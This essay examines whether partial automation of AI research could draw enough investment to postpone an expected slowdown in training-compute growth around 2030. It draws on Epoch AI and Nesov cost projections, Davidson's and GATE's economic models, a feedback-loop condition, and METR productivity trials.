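# Partial Automation of AI Research as a Driver of Continued AI Investment

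## Partial research automation and the expected slowdown in compute growth

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. According to *AI in 2030*, a report Google DeepMind commissioned from the research group Epoch AI, the compute used to train the largest AI models has grown four- to fivefold every year since 2010. Most of the recent growth came from buying more chips. Spending on chips cannot keep multiplying at this pace for long, because a few more such increases would bring it close to the economic output of large countries. Several forecasters therefore expect compute growth to slow around 2030.

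One argument is that partial automation of AI research will postpone the slowdown. On this view, investors will see early gains from automation and expect higher returns from building more, which will draw in capital and speed up the construction of data centres and power supply. A sceptic can accept that AI helps researchers but doubt that the help is large enough, or appears soon enough, to change spending.

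### What partial research automation is

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on an expert workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. It defines AI research and development as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems, including collecting data, devising training methods and designing better chips. It counts any use of AI that accelerates this work as automation, up to full automation, where AI systems drive the entire process. Partial research automation falls short of full automation because AI does some of the tasks, such as coding and running experiments, while people do the rest.

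The split roughly follows job titles. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas get scarce compute. Research engineers write the code, watch the runs for crashes, fix bugs and build datasets. AI has so far helped most with the engineering. One employee of a leading AI company told the workshop that he was using internal tools to generate about a thousand training environments (simulated tasks on which a model practises), far more than he could have built himself. A machine-learning researcher said that, on well-chosen tasks, models could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. But Toner and colleagues also cite a study in which AI tools slowed some developers down.

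A gain on one task is usually much larger than the research speed-up, the factor by which AI help accelerates AI research as a whole. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole job still takes 55% as long as before, a speed-up of about 1.8. The tasks that people still do limit the pace. Full automation would remove that limit, which is why the more dramatic scenarios of runaway AI progress start there. The argument about investment concerns the years before full automation, if it ever comes.

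Partial research automation also differs from the ordinary use of AI in other industries, even when the tool is the same. When engineers at Anthropic use a coding agent to rewrite the software that trains the next model, their work helps improve AI itself. When a bank uses the same agent to maintain its payment system, it pays Anthropic a fee and gets better software, but the work doesn't improve the model. Epoch AI expects uses like the bank's to have the larger economic effect in the near term. Explicit research and development accounts for only about a fifth of the growth in US labour productivity in recent decades, and most of the software work that AI now automates is commercial. Research automation therefore has to produce financial returns for investors mainly indirectly, by improving products that customers outside the AI industry buy.

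### Why compute has grown so fast

Higher spending has driven most of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI finds that larger clusters, with more chips running in parallel, account for most of the growth since 2018, while longer training runs and better hardware contributed less. The upfront cost of the hardware in leading clusters has risen about 1.9x per year. This is capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres, chips and power equipment. It is led by the hyperscalers, the few firms such as Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle that build computing infrastructure at the largest scale. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that their capital expenditure is growing about 70% a year. It projects that all AI capital expenditure will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product.

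Chips have also improved, with performance per dollar growing 1.3x to 1.4x per year, but this explains only a small part of the 4x to 5x annual increase in compute.

The remaining source of growth is a larger share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's figures show the world's installed AI computing power growing about 2.3x per year, much more slowly than the largest training runs. Those runs could outpace the total because each used only about 2.5% of it. OpenAI's computing power also outpaced the total, growing about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimates. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If two companies started with a combined 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80%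 within five.

The leading companies' share of the world's AI compute cannot pass 100%, and spending cannot outgrow the economy indefinitely. Epoch AI calculates that once these companies can no longer raise their share, keeping compute growth at 4x a year would require more than doubling the world's AI capital expenditure every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Otherwise, growth falls to the slower rate set by better chips and ordinary budget growth. The compute saturation point is the date after which growth falls to that rate.

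### Nesov's arithmetic

In 2025, Vladimir Nesov, who posts forecasts of AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, estimated the cost of training systems, meaning all the chips, networks and buildings that a company uses together to train one model. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The largest models of 2024, such as GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3, took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, on systems that had roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cost $4–5 billion to build. For 2026, he estimated that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, with 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, would cost $22–35 billion and could train a model with about 4 × 10²⁷ operations.

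From 2022 to 2026, compute rises about 200-fold, or 14x every two years, while the cost of the system rises about 6x every two years. Most of the difference comes from improving price-performance, the amount of compute a dollar buys, which Nesov estimates grows about 2.2x every two years for a whole data centre. If the cost trend continued, a system would cost about $150 billion in 2028, which he thought borderline plausible, and about $900 billion in 2030. At that point companies would have to pool their resources or stop scaling, unless AI had become an enormous commercial success by then.

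If funding stops growing, compute grows only 2.2x every two years, through better price-performance. Nesov describes this as about 3.3 times slower, meaning that compute takes 3.3 times as long to reach any given multiple of today's level as it does at 14x every two years (ln 14 / ln 2.2 ≈ 3.3). If price-performance improves by a more conservative 1.4x per year, it takes 3.9 times as long. In a longer version of the calculation, with slightly lower costs, the 2,000-fold growth of 2022 to 2028 would take another 22 years to repeat.

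The 2.2x figure is uncertain in both directions. Nvidia earns a large margin on its chips, and if competition or weak demand reduced that margin, compute would get cheaper faster. But this could happen only once, and even cutting the full cost of a system by 60% would save less than three of the 22 years. On the other hand, growing sales of AI chips help pay for the research that improves them, so flat sales might slow the improvement too. An estimate based on supply gives a somewhat smaller slowdown. If factories raise their output of AI chips by 1.3x a year and each unit of chip area gets 1.2x faster each year, compute grows about 1.56x a year, which is a 2.8-fold slowdown. The range of estimates is fairly narrow, and every figure in it is a large slowdown. The result depends much more on the assumption that funding stops growing than on which of these figures is used.

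Nesov has since redone the projection in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), starting from electrical power instead of dollars. He assumes that a leading AI company controls 10 gigawatts of compute at the end of 2027, 17 at the end of 2028, 28 at the end of 2029 and 40 at the end of 2030, and that between a quarter and a third of this goes to pretraining the next year's largest model. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very broad body of data.

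| Year of model | Power used for pretraining | Operations | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 GW | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 6.5x |
| 2027 | 1 GW | 6 × 10²⁷ | 10x |
| 2028 | 3 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ | 15x |
| 2029 | 5 GW | 8 × 10²⁸ | 13x |
| 2030 | 7 GW | 1 × 10²⁹ | 5x |
| 2031 | 11 GW | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 2.8x |

Two-year growth rises from 6.5x in 2026 to roughly the old pace of 14x in 2028 and 2029. It then drops to 5x in 2030 and 2.8x in 2031, which is not far above what price-performance alone would give. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the price of a gigawatt of capacity at up to $50 billion, The Information reports. At that price, the 3 gigawatts behind the 2028 model cost $150 billion, the same as in Nesov's first calculation. The 7 gigawatts behind the 2030 model cost $350 billion, well short of the earlier $900 billion. The newer projection thus has the slowdown built in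 after 2029. Its power figures for 2028 to 2030 follow an estimate of worldwide AI compute by the research firm SemiAnalysis, so they reflect expected supply rather than a separate judgement of what investors would pay.

By the summer of 2026, investors were already willing to pay more than a 2025 guess had assumed the industry could afford. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026) report in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, aims to build 6 to 8 gigawatts or more of capacity in 2027 alone, and they believe it is on track. They estimate the cost at $300–500 billion, on a par with the spending they expect from Amazon's cloud business and Google. These budgets cover far more than one training system, since much of the capacity will run models for customers. Even so, one company plans to spend in 2027 at least twice the sum that looked like a stretch for a 2028 training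 system.

### Two other views of 2030

*The case for AGI by 2030* (Todd, 2025), published on the site of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours as *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, arrives at much the same date. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means roughly AI that matches people at most knowledge work. Benjamin Todd argues that better AI has required exponential growth in both investment and the number of researchers, and that neither can continue. He expects bottlenecks to begin "around 2030" at current rates, and elsewhere gives a range of 2028 to 2032 for the slowdown in compute growth. He concludes that the world will either have AGI by about then or see progress slow considerably. The article is a synthesis and takes many of its growth rates from Epoch AI, so it should not count as an independent measurement of when funding will run out.

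Epoch AI's own report, *AI in 2030*, appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It examined investment, data, chips and power and found that each could support the existing trend until 2030. On that trend, the largest model of 2030 would take about 10²⁹ operations, a thousand times as many as the leading models at the time of writing. Its hardware would cost around $200 billion and draw about 10 gigawatts. AI developers' revenue had been roughly tripling each year. At that rate, it would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, enough to make such an investment conceivable.

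These claims conflict less than they appear to. Epoch AI's finding covers the years up to 2030, while Todd and Nesov are mostly worried about the years after. Epoch AI's estimate of cost in 2030 is $200 billion and Nesov's is $900 billion because Epoch AI assumes hardware costs grow 1.9x per year, while Nesov assumes 6x every two years, or about 2.45x per year. From 2024 to 2030, costs would grow 47-fold at the first rate and more than 200-fold at the second. Their compute projections now agree, since Nesov's 2026 projection for the largest model of 2030 is also 10²⁹ operations.

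By 2026, Epoch AI was also looking past 2030 and had become more cautious. It now holds that the leading companies cannot keep scaling compute at this rate unless AI begins to accelerate economic growth dramatically. It doesn't expect a sudden halt in 2029, because companies could keep adding chips on a flat budget and keep finding better ways to use the ones they have.

### Three meanings of saturation

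People who say that compute will saturate may mean different things. Some may mean that compute will keep growing but more slowly than before, which is the sense used in "compute saturation point". Others may mean that yearly spending will reach a ceiling that investors and lenders refuse to exceed. Others may mean a physical limit, where factories cannot make more chips, or utilities cannot supply more power, at any reasonable price within the period in question.

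Compute growth slows gradually after spending reaches a ceiling. Suppose a company has been tripling the compute it buys each year, and then holds its budget flat while chips improve 1.4x a year. If it retires nothing, its total stock grows 1.9x in the first flat year, 1.7x in the second and 1.6x in the third, with annual growth then falling towards 1.4x. Observers might disagree for some time about whether saturation had begun.

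The argument from research automation can raise the limit on AI spending, because that limit depends largely on what investors believe about future returns. Epoch AI calls investment the largest uncertainty in its projections and notes that companies can invest far ahead of the returns they expect. It adds that the trend could shift upwards if further scaling makes markets more confident. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) gives a recent example of such lending, tracing nearly $50 billion of debt behind chips and data centres for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the plan. Lenders committed much of the money before Anthropic's revenue took off. However, they did not rely on Anthropic's prospects alone, because Google and Broadcom, which both profit from the project, agreed to cover part of the losses if payments stopped.

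More spending can also ease physical limits, but only after a lead time, the time between deciding to build capacity and being able to use it. Epoch AI's best guess, in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, is that longer lead times alone would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. Until new capacity opens, extra money mostly raises the price of existing capacity. There are already signs of this. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to buying by Anthropic and OpenAI.

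Investment driven by partial automation can postpone the compute saturation point only to the extent that funding limits compute. Nesov thinks AI companies could plausibly reach revenues of a trillion dollars before 2030–2032, which would pay for training systems of 30 to 50 gigawatts. He still expects such systems only around the mid-2030s, because the supply chain has to grow first. On his view, commercial success would prolong a period of slower growth rather than sustain the recent pace.

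### Two feedback loops

The argument relies on an economic feedback loop: better AI raises revenue or output, which pays for more compute, which makes better AI. This differs from the software feedback loop, in which better AI improves algorithms and so makes better AI with a fixed stock of chips. Research automation contributes to both loops, and economists have built formal models of each. The software loop can run inside a single company, at the speed of its experiments, and outsiders might notice little until late. But researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a fixed stock of chips may limit this loop. The economic loop depends on customers, lenders, chip factories and building sites, each of which adds delay and can stop the loop. However, it does not require AI to take over research or progress to feed on itself. A modest research speed-up could be enough, provided that it improves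 products people pay for and that investors take the improvement as a sign of more to come. A strong software loop would also make the slowdown in compute matter less, because AI would keep improving on existing chips. The economic loop matters most if the software loop is weak and further progress still depends on buying more chips.

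## The feedback argument and the models that contain it

Partial research automation can postpone the compute saturation point through the economic feedback loop only if five premises hold:

1. AI help makes AI research as a whole faster, beyond speeding up single tasks such as coding.
2. The faster research leads to revenue that outsiders can see, or to promises of revenue that they believe.
3. Investors then raise the returns they expect from spending on AI.
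4. AI companies and their suppliers can find the capital to act on those expectations.
5. The capital becomes working compute soon enough to matter for a slowdown around 2030.

### If a premise is false

Suppose AI tools save engineers hours of typing, but research goes no faster because researchers still have to wait for chips to run experiments. Investment in AI could still keep rising because banks and software companies would keep buying AI products. Any delay to the slowdown would then come mostly from ordinary sales rather than research automation.

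Research could also speed up without bringing in any money. Competing labs might all improve at the same rate and cut their prices to match, or the gains might be mainly in narrow skills that few customers pay for. The software feedback loop could still run inside the labs, but only on the chips their existing budgets could buy.

Even rapid revenue growth may not change investors' plans. A lender who financed a data centre expecting revenue to triple each year learns nothing new when it does. Investors might also expect most of the gains to go to customers because of competition. In either case, AI improves but spending follows the path it would have taken without the gains, including the slowdown.

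Investors who expect higher returns may still lack the money. A pension fund that wants to invest in AI data centres will usually limit how much of its portfolio goes into them, and a company that has spent its own cash has to borrow at the rate lenders ask. If capital is short, that rate rises until some plans become unprofitable.

Finally, the money may come too late to postpone a slowdown in compute growth. Epoch AI estimates that a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five years to build, so one ordered in 2027 would start delivering chips in 2031 or 2032. If growth has slowed by then, the new factories could still revive it.

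Each of the five premises can hold to a greater or lesser degree, and weaknesses multiply along the chain. Suppose, for illustration, that a 20% research speed-up raises revenue by 10%, that this raises planned investment by 5%, and that half of that increase becomes compute by 2030. The 20% speed-up then produces only 2.5% more compute, although no single link is very weak. Economists describe each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. The strength of a feedback loop is the product of its elasticities.

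Several formal models contain a version of this argument. They differ most in how they treat the investors' decision.

### Davidson's "wake-up"

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) presents one of the early models, built for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, weighting tasks by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from the change and could make it within a year if they prioritised it.

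The model tracks the effective compute in the largest training run, which is the product of three quantities: the quality of the algorithms, the amount of compute a dollar buys, and the dollars spent. As effective compute grows, AI can do more tasks, including some of the research on chips and algorithms, which makes effective compute grow faster. Under Davidson's best guesses, full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation. Rising human investment alone would produce that increase in about 12 years. With AI also doing part of the work, it would take about five.

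In the model, human investment speeds up when the relevant people "wake up" to the economic and strategic potential of AI. Davidson's best guess is that this happens once AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. He values 20% automation at roughly $10 trillion a year, so at that rate 6% would be worth about $3 trillion a year. These figures are the value AI could add if companies used it wherever it was profitable, and actual revenue could be far lower.

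After the wake-up, growth in the people and equipment used in hardware research rises from about 4% to about 17% a year, which doubles them every four years. Growth in software research rises much less, from about 20% to 25% a year, because that field was already growing fast. Worldwide spending on chips doubles about every three years after the wake-up. The share of the world's chips used in the largest training run also rises until it reaches a cap. Davidson gives the rise as about 3x a year, but the 72% growth rate he gives beside this figure works out nearer 2x.

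Davidson took these rates from rough historical comparisons. For hardware research, he looked at past growth in that field and at US defence and space research after the Second World War. For chip spending, he looked at recent semiconductor revenue, the time needed to build a factory, and the wartime expansion of munitions production. He also found that a jump in research spending takes effect slowly, because his model depends on cumulative spending. When annual spending switches to 17% growth, cumulative spending takes about eight years to start growing faster than 10% a year.

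Automation also increases investment by raising economic growth, since spending on training rises with the economy. If world growth went from 3% to 7% a year, growth in training spending would also rise by four percentage points. This effect is small compared with the wake-up.

The model also includes a slowdown in compute growth. In a simple version without AI automation, effective compute in the largest run grows about 5x a year at first, then about 2.5x a year once companies can no longer devote a larger share of the world's chips to one run. The burst of growth from the wake-up therefore ends at a limit, much like the limit on the leading companies' share of world compute.

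Spending has since grown faster than Davidson assumed. Epoch AI estimates that the hyperscalers' capital expenditure is growing by 70% a year, which doubles it in about 16 months, less than half the three years he assumed. Either AI passed the 6% mark early or investors didn't wait for it. The second explanation would favour the argument from research automation, because it would mean that investors act on modest evidence. But much of the response would then have already happened, so less would follow when research gains become more visible.

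The model cannot show which explanation is right, because it contains no investors weighing costs against returns. Davidson lists among its limitations that it leaves out the incentives to invest and relies on "hacky assumptions" about spending before and after the wake-up. The money could come from companies that reinvest their revenue or from outsiders impressed by demonstrations, and he models neither in detail. The model therefore represents the second, third and fourth premises as a single assumed jump in growth rates. Its results can show what follows if investors respond this way, but they are not evidence that investors will.

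The date of the wake-up also depends on an arbitrary choice about how task difficulty is distributed. The model's code calculates the compute required for every level of automation from the compute needed for full automation and the gap between that and the compute needed for 20%. On Davidson's best guesses, full automation takes 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms, 20% takes 10³², and 6% takes about 5 × 10³⁰. If the hardest tasks turned out to be a thousand times harder, full automation would take 10³⁹ operations, while 20% would still take 10³². The formula would then stretch the whole curve, lowering the requirement for 6% about tenfold even though nobody had learned anything about the easy tasks. The wake-up would come about two and a half years earlier.

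If tasks above the 20% mark vary widely in difficulty, tasks below it may too, which is some reason to link the two ends of the curve. But setting the requirements for easy tasks separately is just as reasonable, and then the same change does not move the wake-up date. This problem affects the headline results less, because they measure the time from 20% to 100%, after the wake-up. But predicting when investors will respond depends on the wake-up date, and the model gives little reason to trust any particular date.

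### GATE and the $25 trillion optimum

In Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, *GATE* (2025), investment follows from incentives. The model has three connected parts. Investment in chips, data centres and research produces effective compute. Effective compute determines how many tasks AI can automate and how many "digital workers" can do them. Automation then raises output, part of which pays for more AI.

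A social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who controls the whole economy, makes the investment decisions. The planner chooses how much to consume and invest to maximize the present value of all future consumption, and has perfect foresight in the standard version. Economists often use this device so that they don't have to guess how competition between firms will work out. Adjustment costs make it expensive to build up capital very quickly, which keeps the planner from making all the investments at once.

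In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that, with the default settings, the planner's optimal AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. They attribute this figure mainly to the value of full automation. The world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would direct much of that sum to AI, so achieving it a year earlier could be worth tens of trillions of dollars. The planner therefore invests long before AI produces much of value.

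In its short introduction to the *GATE* paper (2025), Epoch AI described an immediate investment of 20% of world output as unrealistic and advised readers to treat the results as qualitative. In a later article on lead times, it wrote that the model "dubiously" finds it optimal to invest $25 trillion. It argued that returns are deeply uncertain and that overestimating them becomes very costly at this scale. Investors are more likely to increase compute tenfold, see what it earns and then decide whether to do so again. GATE also doesn't explicitly model the years of waiting at each step.

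Potlogea and Ho made two adjustments to try to lower their estimate of optimal investment. The first accounts for a company capturing only part of the benefit of its AI research, since rivals copy its ideas. This alone barely changed investment in 2025. The second adds uncertainty about how far automation can go, with a 50% chance that AI can never do more than 30% of tasks. With both adjustments, the optimum fell from 24% to about 15% of world output. That is still more than $15 trillion, around 15 times the $1 trillion that AI capital expenditure may approach in 2026. The optimum stays high because even a 50% chance of such large gains justifies heavy spending.

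They offer other possible reasons for the gap, including fear of future regulation or taxes on AI profits, the unknown cost of automating physical work, and conformism among investors. They cannot say which matters most. They still take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but add that this has to be weighed against the harm AI might do.

This conclusion may not apply to companies. If AI makes a good much cheaper, the planner counts the whole gain, while a company counts only what it can charge. The planner can also move resources from consumption to data centres without having to persuade lenders. GATE therefore assumes the second and fourth premises. It does weaken the sceptical claim that AI could never be valuable enough to justify much more investment than today's, but doubts remain about who would capture that value and when.

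The version with perfect foresight also differs from the argument from research automation in a less obvious way. In that argument, early gains change investment because they provide new information. A planner with perfect foresight has already planned for every future gain, so an early success does not change the plan. Only the version with uncertainty allows for this effect, because its planner revises beliefs about automation as results come in.

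### When the loops speed up on their own

Neither model gives a simple test of whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. In 2026 Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek published a general theory of growth in systems where several technologies and the economy feed one another. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) restates the theory's main result for AI.

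The result gives a condition for "self-sustaining acceleration," in which the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency keeps rising as efficiency improves, even though inputs from outside the feedback loops, such as the number of human researchers, stay fixed. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so it doubles when the required compute halves. The general test uses a matrix that records how strongly each accumulating input, such as chips or data, adds to the growth of the others. Acceleration follows if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the overall strength of feedback, is greater than one. For AI, the test reduces to adding up the strengths of three loops.

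In the core loop, a form of the software feedback loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, which leads to still better algorithms. In the second loop, more capable AI earns money that pays for training compute and data, which make AI more capable. This loop works even if AI does no research. In the third loop, the money pays for research compute, used both for experiments and for running AI systems that do research, and this leads to better algorithms.

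With one letter for each elasticity, the condition is:

r·u·a + y·(t + d) + r·a·s·y > 1

| Letter | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| r | Eventual rise in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort | 1 |
| u | Rise in research effort from 1% more capability | 0.09 |
| a | Rise in capability from 1% more algorithmic efficiency | 6.5 |
| t | Rise in capability from 1% more training compute | 6.5 |
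| d | Rise in capability from 1% more data | Left out |
| s | Share of research effort that comes from compute | 0.6 |
| y | Rise in the budget, or in economic output, from 1% more capability | To be found |

The first product is the core loop, the second is the loop through training, and the third is the loop through research compute. The return to research, r, accounts for ideas becoming harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by comparing the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research inputs. Both have roughly tripled each year, which gives r = 1. The formula assumes that purchases of compute and data rise in proportion to the budget.

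The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of that score, so each elasticity involving capability can be read per ECI point. A value of 0.09 for u means that a model one point better raises research effort by about 9%. A value of 6.5 for t means that ten times as much training compute adds about 15 points. They report a one-point difference between two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

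### An illustrative calculation

Cunningham and colleagues quantify only the core loop and leave the full condition for future work. The example below extends their figures to the economic loops. It is illustrative because it assumes that compute supplies 60% of research effort and that extra data contributes nothing.

The core loop is 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.59. The 0.09 is the research gain per ECI point, based on a fourfold speed-up that Anthropic staff reported for themselves. Cunningham and colleagues think that speed-up is very likely an overestimate. Even so, the gain is well below the roughly 15% per ECI point that the core loop alone would need to reach one.

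The loop through training adds 6.5 × y, and the loop through research compute adds 1 × 6.5 × 0.6 × y, or 3.9 × y. The total, 0.585 + 10.4 × y, exceeds 1 when y is greater than about 0.04. This means each additional ECI point has to raise the lab's budget by more than about 4%.

The assumption about compute's share makes only a modest difference. If compute supplied 40% of research effort, the budget would have to rise by 4.6% per point, and at 80% by 3.5%. An older estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite put researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of training models, so 60% for compute is at least a reasonable guess. The research gain matters more:

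| Research gain per ECI point | Core loop | Budget rise needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 9.6% |
| 3% | 0.20 | 7.7% |
| 6% | 0.39 | 5.9% |
| 9% | 0.59 | 4.0% |
| 12% | 0.78 | 2.1% |

Research automation and investment can therefore partly substitute for each other. The more AI speeds up research, the less investors have to respond for the loops to sustain themselves. The first row also shows that the economic loops could sustain themselves without research automation if budgets responded strongly enough. Rapid growth in AI spending therefore does not prove that research automation caused it.

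Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At 4% a point, the better model would have to bring in a budget nearly twice as large. The revenue of AI labs has grown around threefold a year, which makes this requirement look easier to meet than it is, because y should include only the growth that comes from better models. Revenue also grows because more people hear about AI, companies slowly learn to use it, and labs hire salespeople.

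The size of y is the most vulnerable part of the argument from research automation, because y combines the second, third and fourth premises and covers every step from a more capable model to a larger budget. Cunningham and colleagues point out that expectations finance the labs far more than current revenue does. To estimate y, they would like to know how a lab's cost of raising equity or debt changes when its models improve, but no one has published a credible estimate.

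The example also assumes that algorithms and training compute have the same effect on capability, 6.5, which may stop being true just when compute growth slows. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that recent algorithmic progress has helped more at large scale than at small scale. If new algorithms are useful only with ever larger training runs, a slowdown in compute would weaken the core loop as well, making the software feedback loop a poor substitute for more chips.

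### One company and the whole economy

The same formula can describe a single lab or a whole economy, depending on whether y stands for the lab's budget or for economic output. Cunningham and colleagues note that a growing lab can afford more chips "without substantially altering factor prices", the prices of the things it buys. If every lab buys more chips at once, the price rises, and a 1% larger budget buys less than 1% more compute. The 30% rise in chip rental prices in early 2026 is an example of such an increase.

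Some of what a lab gains also comes from its rivals. If a better model from Anthropic wins customers from OpenAI, Anthropic's budget rises and OpenAI's falls, and the industry may have no more to spend on compute than before. The same is true when investors sell shares in one AI company to buy shares in another. Each lab could then measure a substantial y for itself even if y for the industry were close to zero.

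For the economy as a whole, the evidence suggests an effect far smaller than 4%. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten had seen no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years, and on average they expected AI to raise their firm's output by 0.8% over the next three. At the recent pace, the ECI would rise by at least 30 points in three years, so the expected effect is under 0.03% of output per point. The executives may well be too cautious, but their estimate would have to be too low by a factor of more than 100 for the economy-wide condition to hold.

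The AI industry lies between these cases. Its effect on prices is too large to ignore, but its capital expenditure is still almost 1% of world output, so it can grow much faster than the economy by taking a larger share. The economy-wide version of the formula leaves this out because it assumes that investment in compute rises only in proportion to output. Going from 1% to 5% of world output would multiply spending by five even without economic growth, but this can happen only once, and it depends on investors expecting the spending to be profitable.

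### Why a weaker loop can still postpone the slowdown

If the loops add up to less than one, growth cannot accelerate without outside help. Accelerating without it requires much stronger feedback than postponing a slowdown does. AI companies do have outside funding, such as profits from Google's advertising business and money from investors who simply believe in AI, and loops that add up to less than one still increase the effect of that funding.

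In the example, suppose the number of researchers stays fixed and a lab's budget and compute grow at the same steady rate, g. More compute and more capable AI both speed up research. Once growth has settled, algorithmic efficiency grows at (0.6 + 0.585) / (1 − 0.585) times g, or about 2.9g. Capability rises by 6.5 × (g + 2.9g), or about 25g ECI points a year. If each point raises the budget by 2%, half of what the full condition requires, the loop supplies 0.02 × 25g, or half of g, and outside sources need to supply the other half. A budget that would have grown 20% a year on outside money alone would therefore grow about 40%.

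This figure is probably too high for the next few years, since the full effect takes time to build up. Algorithmic efficiency and research compute have recently grown at about the same rate, rather than at a ratio of 2.9 to one. If that continued, the same 2% response would turn growth of 20% into about 27%. Even this would keep compute growth above the slower rate for longer, if suppliers could deliver the chips and power. The formula includes no delays, so it treats a larger budget as buying working compute immediately.

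The benefit also shrinks as the industry grows. While AI spending is a small part of the economy, a better model can attract money from almost anywhere. As AI takes up a larger share of the world's investment, less is left to attract, and y for the industry falls towards the value for the whole economy. At the executives' 0.03% per point, the loop would add less than 1% to the growth that outside funding could support.

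## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

The first premise is that AI help makes AI research as a whole faster. Most published figures cover only particular tasks. For example, Toner and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that a coding agent helps its security engineers during incidents, cutting the time they spend on problems that used to take 10 to 15 minutes of reading through code to a third. If such problems used to take up a tenth of an engineer's week, the week's work would go only about 7% faster.

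### From one task to the whole job

A simple formula, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, gives the overall gain:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of working time spent, before AI, on the tasks AI now helps with, and s is the factor by which AI speeds up those tasks. Suppose AI makes half of a 100-hour job four times as fast. That half then takes 12.5 hours and the other half still takes 50, so the whole job takes 62.5 hours, a speed-up of 1.6. Even if AI did its half instantly, the speed-up would be only 2.

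| Share of work AI helps with | Tasks 2x as fast | Tasks 4x as fast | Tasks 10x as fast | Tasks take no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 75% | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 10 |

Once AI is fairly good at a task, making it better at that task adds little compared with extending it to more of the job. Anthropic has already run into this limit. Its engineers now produce so much code with AI that human review has become a new bottleneck, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*.

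The formula assumes that people keep doing the same tasks, but they do more of whatever AI speeds up. Some of this extra work has little value, such as a dashboard that a researcher would never have built by hand, while some is valuable and would not otherwise have been done. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic's model Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years. The research speed-up therefore cannot be calculated from task gains alone, so several groups have tried to measure the effect of AI on whole days or months of work.

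### Two randomised trials

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran its first trial with 16 experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

METR (2026) repeated the trial from August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, who submitted more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more), a speed-up of about 1.2, and by 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both confidence intervals include zero.

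METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Many developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Others found it hard to log their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running.

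Missing tasks like these could matter a lot. If they made up a fifth of the developers' work and AI made them ten times as fast, while the other tasks took 18% less time, the overall speed-up would be about 1.5 times instead of 1.2. This is only an illustration, because METR hasn't measured the missing share, but it suggests that the trial is compatible with a true gain well above the measured one.

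The trials also covered software maintenance rather than AI research. Unlike open-source developers, AI researchers often have to wait for a training run to finish before they can continue.

### What technical workers report

Surveys don't require people to work without AI, but they depend on guesses. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked about the value of the work, for example how many months the respondent would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. The median answers to three versions of this question were between 1.4x and 2x.

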